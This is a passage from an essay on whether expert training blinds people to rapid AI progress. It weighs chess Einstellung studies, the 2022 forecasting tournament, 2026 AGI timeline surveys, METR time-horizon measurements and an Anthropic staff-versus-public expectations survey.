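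An opinion is more informative when it is unexpected. On the same figures, the blinded experts take seriously 2 of the 20 true scenarios and 4 of the 80 false ones, so when they take a scenario seriously, the probability that it is true rises from 20 percent to 33 percent. When believers who accept almost anything decline to endorse a scenario, that probability falls from 20 percent to 11 percent.

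The number of experts who agree can also mislead. If sharp-eyed experts judge independently, a second dismissal lowers the probability from about 7 percent to 2. But if a hundred experts would all give the same answer because they learned the same assumption from the same textbooks, the other ninety-nine add almost nothing to the first. This is equally true of a community of believers who have read the same few authors.

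### What a fair charge must supply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, argued in his Slate Star Codex post *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that it is easy to invent a bias for anybody. In a debate about colonies on the moon, for example, supporters could be accused of having watched too much science fiction and opponents of being Luddites. Each side would find the other's bias obvious and its own irrelevant. He still thought a charge of bias fair if it gives people surprising information, puts a number on the bias or points to a less biased source. "The drug's manufacturer paid for the study" passes this test because readers may not have known it and can look for independent studies instead.

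Anyone who accuses a group of educated incapacity should begin by naming the assumption that the group's training taught them. Byrnes did this when he said that economics students learn to class AGI as capital. Newport's charge is vaguer, because spending years asking what would follow if superintelligence existed does not obviously teach anyone that it will exist.

The accuser then needs a reason to think the assumption fails in this case, because most of what experts learn to take for granted is true. That reason can't rest on the experts' disagreement with the accuser. Byrnes's reason was that AGI could find its own work and build more of itself. Kapoor and colleagues can point to clinical trials, which would still take time even if AI designed every drug in an afternoon. People can examine either reason without knowing anything about the other side's education.

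Comparing economists with informed people who lack their training would show whether the training is to blame, but the evidence for such a comparison is thin. One commenter on Byrnes's essay wrote that almost everywhere in academia, the mainstream view is to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade, which would make economics training an unlikely cause. An economist replied that colleagues seemed less able to grasp the consequences of AGI than people picked more or less at random. The survey by Karger and colleagues is better evidence than either remark, but it could not separate the effects of training from those of career choice. Newport's explanation has a similar problem, because some people without a rationalist upbringing also think superintelligence could arrive within decades. Byrnes pointed to François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, prominent AI researchers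 who are sceptical of language models but think superintelligence is plausible or even likely within 20 years.

Finally, the charge should lead to a prediction about the experts themselves that could fail. Predictions about AI would show only who had been right about AI, and people can be wrong without being blind. Such predictions may also be hard to find. In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, as they reported in Asterisk, could not find any. If economics courses cause the blindness, students should become worse at describing AGI scenarios between their first year and their last, compared with similar students in other subjects. If AI researchers overlook institutions because they have never worked in one that moves slowly, those who spend a few years at a hospital or a drug regulator should come to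 expect longer delays from the same AI capabilities. If their forecasts stay the same, the missing experience was probably not the cause.

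## Does expertise blind people, and did it blind forecasters of AI?

Kahn's argument contains two testable claims, that blindness grows with expertise and that amateurs often see what experts miss. One could be true without the other. For example, training might blind experts to a solution that amateurs also miss because they know too little. Chess is well suited to testing these claims because ratings measure skill precisely and strong players can establish which move is best.

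### Familiar moves in chess

In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency of a familiar solution to keep a person from finding a better one. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. A shorter method also worked on the next two puzzles, but over 80 percent of people missed it. When only the shorter method would work, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of people who had not practised the longer one.

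Solving five puzzles does not make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, looked for the effect in 34 strong chess players. They showed each player a position with two ways to win. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move pattern most players learn as children, and the other was a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw nearly the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them now found the three-move win, so lack of knowledge had not been the problem.

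A second experiment used five positions in which a familiar move was tempting but another was better. Every expert found the better move in the easiest position, so the results below cover the other four. In both experiments, 24 weaker players tried the versions without the familiar solution. The table compares the two groups and gives skill in standard deviations above the average rated player.

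| Experts, with the familiar solution available | First experiment | Second experiment | Weaker players, with the familiar solution removed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (5 above)* | 50% | 92% | Class A (2 above) | 63% | 91% |
| Masters (4 above) | 18% | 69% | Class B (1 above) | 13% | 66% |
| Candidate Masters (3 above) | 0% | 35% | Class C (average) | 0% | 47% |

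*The second experiment's figure includes grandmasters.

The familiar solution cut the experts' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker, who would normally have no chance against them. In the first experiment, all the experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win, and those who failed to find it searched for about as long as those who succeeded. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions predicted on average that 74 percent of Masters would find the shorter win, but only 18 percent did.

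These results support Kahn's idea that knowledge can hide a solution, but contradict his claim that the problem gets worse with expertise. All six grandmasters in the first experiment found the shorter win, and none of the 11 Candidate Masters did. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the original position to several players below Candidate Master, and all of them missed the shorter win. On the second experiment's four harder positions, players at this lower level did far worse than the Candidate Masters.

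In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested how bad a familiar move has to be before experts reject it. They tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at that part of the board throughout. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most club players avoided it too.

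Experts may therefore be most at risk from a method that works well enough that they see no reason to question it. A forecasting rule that has been roughly right for decades could be one. But experts sometimes struggle to reject a familiar answer even when it is bad. In one chess position used by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13 percent of Candidate Masters found the right move.

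Chess doesn't capture all of what Kahn had in mind, because the better move still follows rules that every player knows. Some people expect AI to change the economy in a way that is more like changing the rules. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg in which people played bridge under altered rules. Deep changes disrupted the experts' play more than the novices', but the experts still played the altered game better. If that pattern holds elsewhere, experts could lose much of their advantage after a radical change and still be better guides than amateurs.

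### What outsiders publish after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die, not because they change their minds. Earlier researchers found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) instead studied ordinary progress in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They took 3,076 small research areas in which these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientist had not died.

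After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the area than expected from the comparison, while non-collaborators published 8.6 percent more. Non-collaborators published about 38 percent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent, but no more in the least-cited quarter. Their additional papers addressed the area's central questions but drew on more recent ideas and on literature from outside the area.

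This is some of the best evidence that outsiders can contribute what insiders don't. But these outsiders were mostly working scientists who had published little or nothing in that area, not amateurs in Kahn's sense. People publishing their first paper of any kind wrote only about 1 percent of the papers whose authors the study could trace. Training in a neighbouring framework seems to have helped the outsiders.

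The study also gives little reason to think the leading scientists were blind. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether they had kept rivals out, and found that in the five years before their deaths only three had sat on the main government funding panels and only three had edited journals. The increase was larger when the scientist who died had been especially eminent, which suggests outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Aaronson deferred to specialists in the same way over his chatbot idea.

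The newcomers did not overturn what the field believed. They also wrote less elsewhere, so their total output did not rise. The study shows that a dominant expert can affect which ideas people pursue, but it can't show that science as a whole would have advanced faster without one.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasts about AI allow a more direct test, because some of the events have now happened. Between June and October 2022, 169 people, including domain experts and superforecasters, took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, including some about AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the actual results on four AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

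| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

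Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so more. They are closer to Kahn's amateur than the domain experts are, since they had shown good general judgment and weren't chosen for their knowledge of AI. If training in AI had kept specialists from seeing rapid progress coming, the superforecasters should have given it a higher probability than the domain experts did, but they gave it less than half the probability.

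Assigning an event a low probability is not blindness in Kahn's sense, and events given 8.6 percent should happen about one time in twelve. Faster progress in AI made all four results more likely, so they are not independent failures.

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The median domain expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, the domain experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The domain experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Optimism about technology, as well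 as knowledge, may therefore partly explain their better AI forecasts.

Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is the distance between the middle of a group and its 3rd percentile. Kahn never claimed that amateurs do better on ordinary questions, so this result does not refute him. But anyone who wants to rely on amateurs for exceptional questions has to explain how to recognise those questions in advance, and the tournament produced no evidence that the public can.

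Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts no change will score well on such questions and still miss every breakthrough, so a good overall record is weak evidence of skill at foreseeing the possibilities Kahn wrote about. Accuracy on the 38 questions also did not predict what participants believed about long-term risks to humanity.

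### What experts expected in 2026

Experts' expectations have since risen, and the difference between the groups has changed. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked when AGI would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

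The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the median expert's answers imply that the probability reaches 50 percent sometime between 2050 and 2065. The wording also makes the answer depend on the panel's judgment. If its members had an educated incapacity about AGI, they might be slow to agree that it had arrived, and a forecaster who expected this should give a later date.

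METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a system can complete at a given success rate. The panel also forecast the longest time horizon that any system would reach by the end of 2026 at an 80 percent success rate. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks later and before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, so most of the growth the panel had expected over eight months had already happened.

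The panel's medians will almost certainly prove too low, since a further increase of about 10 percent would pass 3.4 hours. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Horizons at 50 percent success are longer for the same system, so they cannot be used to grade the panel's forecast.

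The public again expected slower progress than the experts did. The median forecast for when a system would manage eight-hour software tasks at 80 percent success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. So if experts are underestimating AI, most of the public is underestimating it more.

The measure itself may be misleading. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to include the uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A larger objection concerns the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR's 80 percent horizons from the models' scores on a general index of ability and compared them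 with figures from inside OpenAI and Google for real research work at the same success rate. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap resembles the one Kapoor and colleagues described between checkable tasks and open-ended work.

### Insiders and outsiders

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect far faster change than the panel did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They meant, roughly, that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their definitions differ from the panel's, and they had six more months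 of evidence, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of about two decades.

They had changed their minds quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Their main new evidence was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been under 4 percent.

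The same group had also erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later raised to about 75 percent. People who had spent years thinking about rapid AI progress first expected too much and then too little. They published both errors and revised their forecasts, which shows that they could perceive the evidence. But accepting evidence about speed is easier than noticing an assumption that everyone in the group shares.

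Anthropic's staff are closer to the technology than the public is, and their expectations are very different. In August 2026 Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked staff and American adults mostly the same questions. Ninety-one percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of adults. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples contained 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

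Some of the differing forecasts are compatible. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Both groups could be right, because they were describing different jobs. AI does well at much more of the work in a company of programmers and researchers than in a hospital or on a building site. Differing forecasts of a Nobel-level discovery do conflict, because everyone was forecasting the same event.

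Staff's greater knowledge of AI could explain that disagreement. They use AI intensively, and some see models and results before the public does. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults. Staff who have watched several generations of models improve may have good reason to expect the next ones to improve too.

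A shared blind spot would produce the same survey result. Staff may expect progress in laboratories to resemble progress in code. Career choice may also play a part, as in the survey by Karger and colleagues, and many staff have money at stake. Colleagues hear the same arguments every day, so their 1,334 answers are far from independent. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for green technology.

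The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if outsiders could see the insiders' evidence. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, found evidence of real acceleration, which supports the explanation from knowledge. But METR's researchers are also AI specialists and may share some of the staff's assumptions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Outsiders who doubt the staff's forecasts may therefore do so because they have less evidence, not because of educated incapacity.
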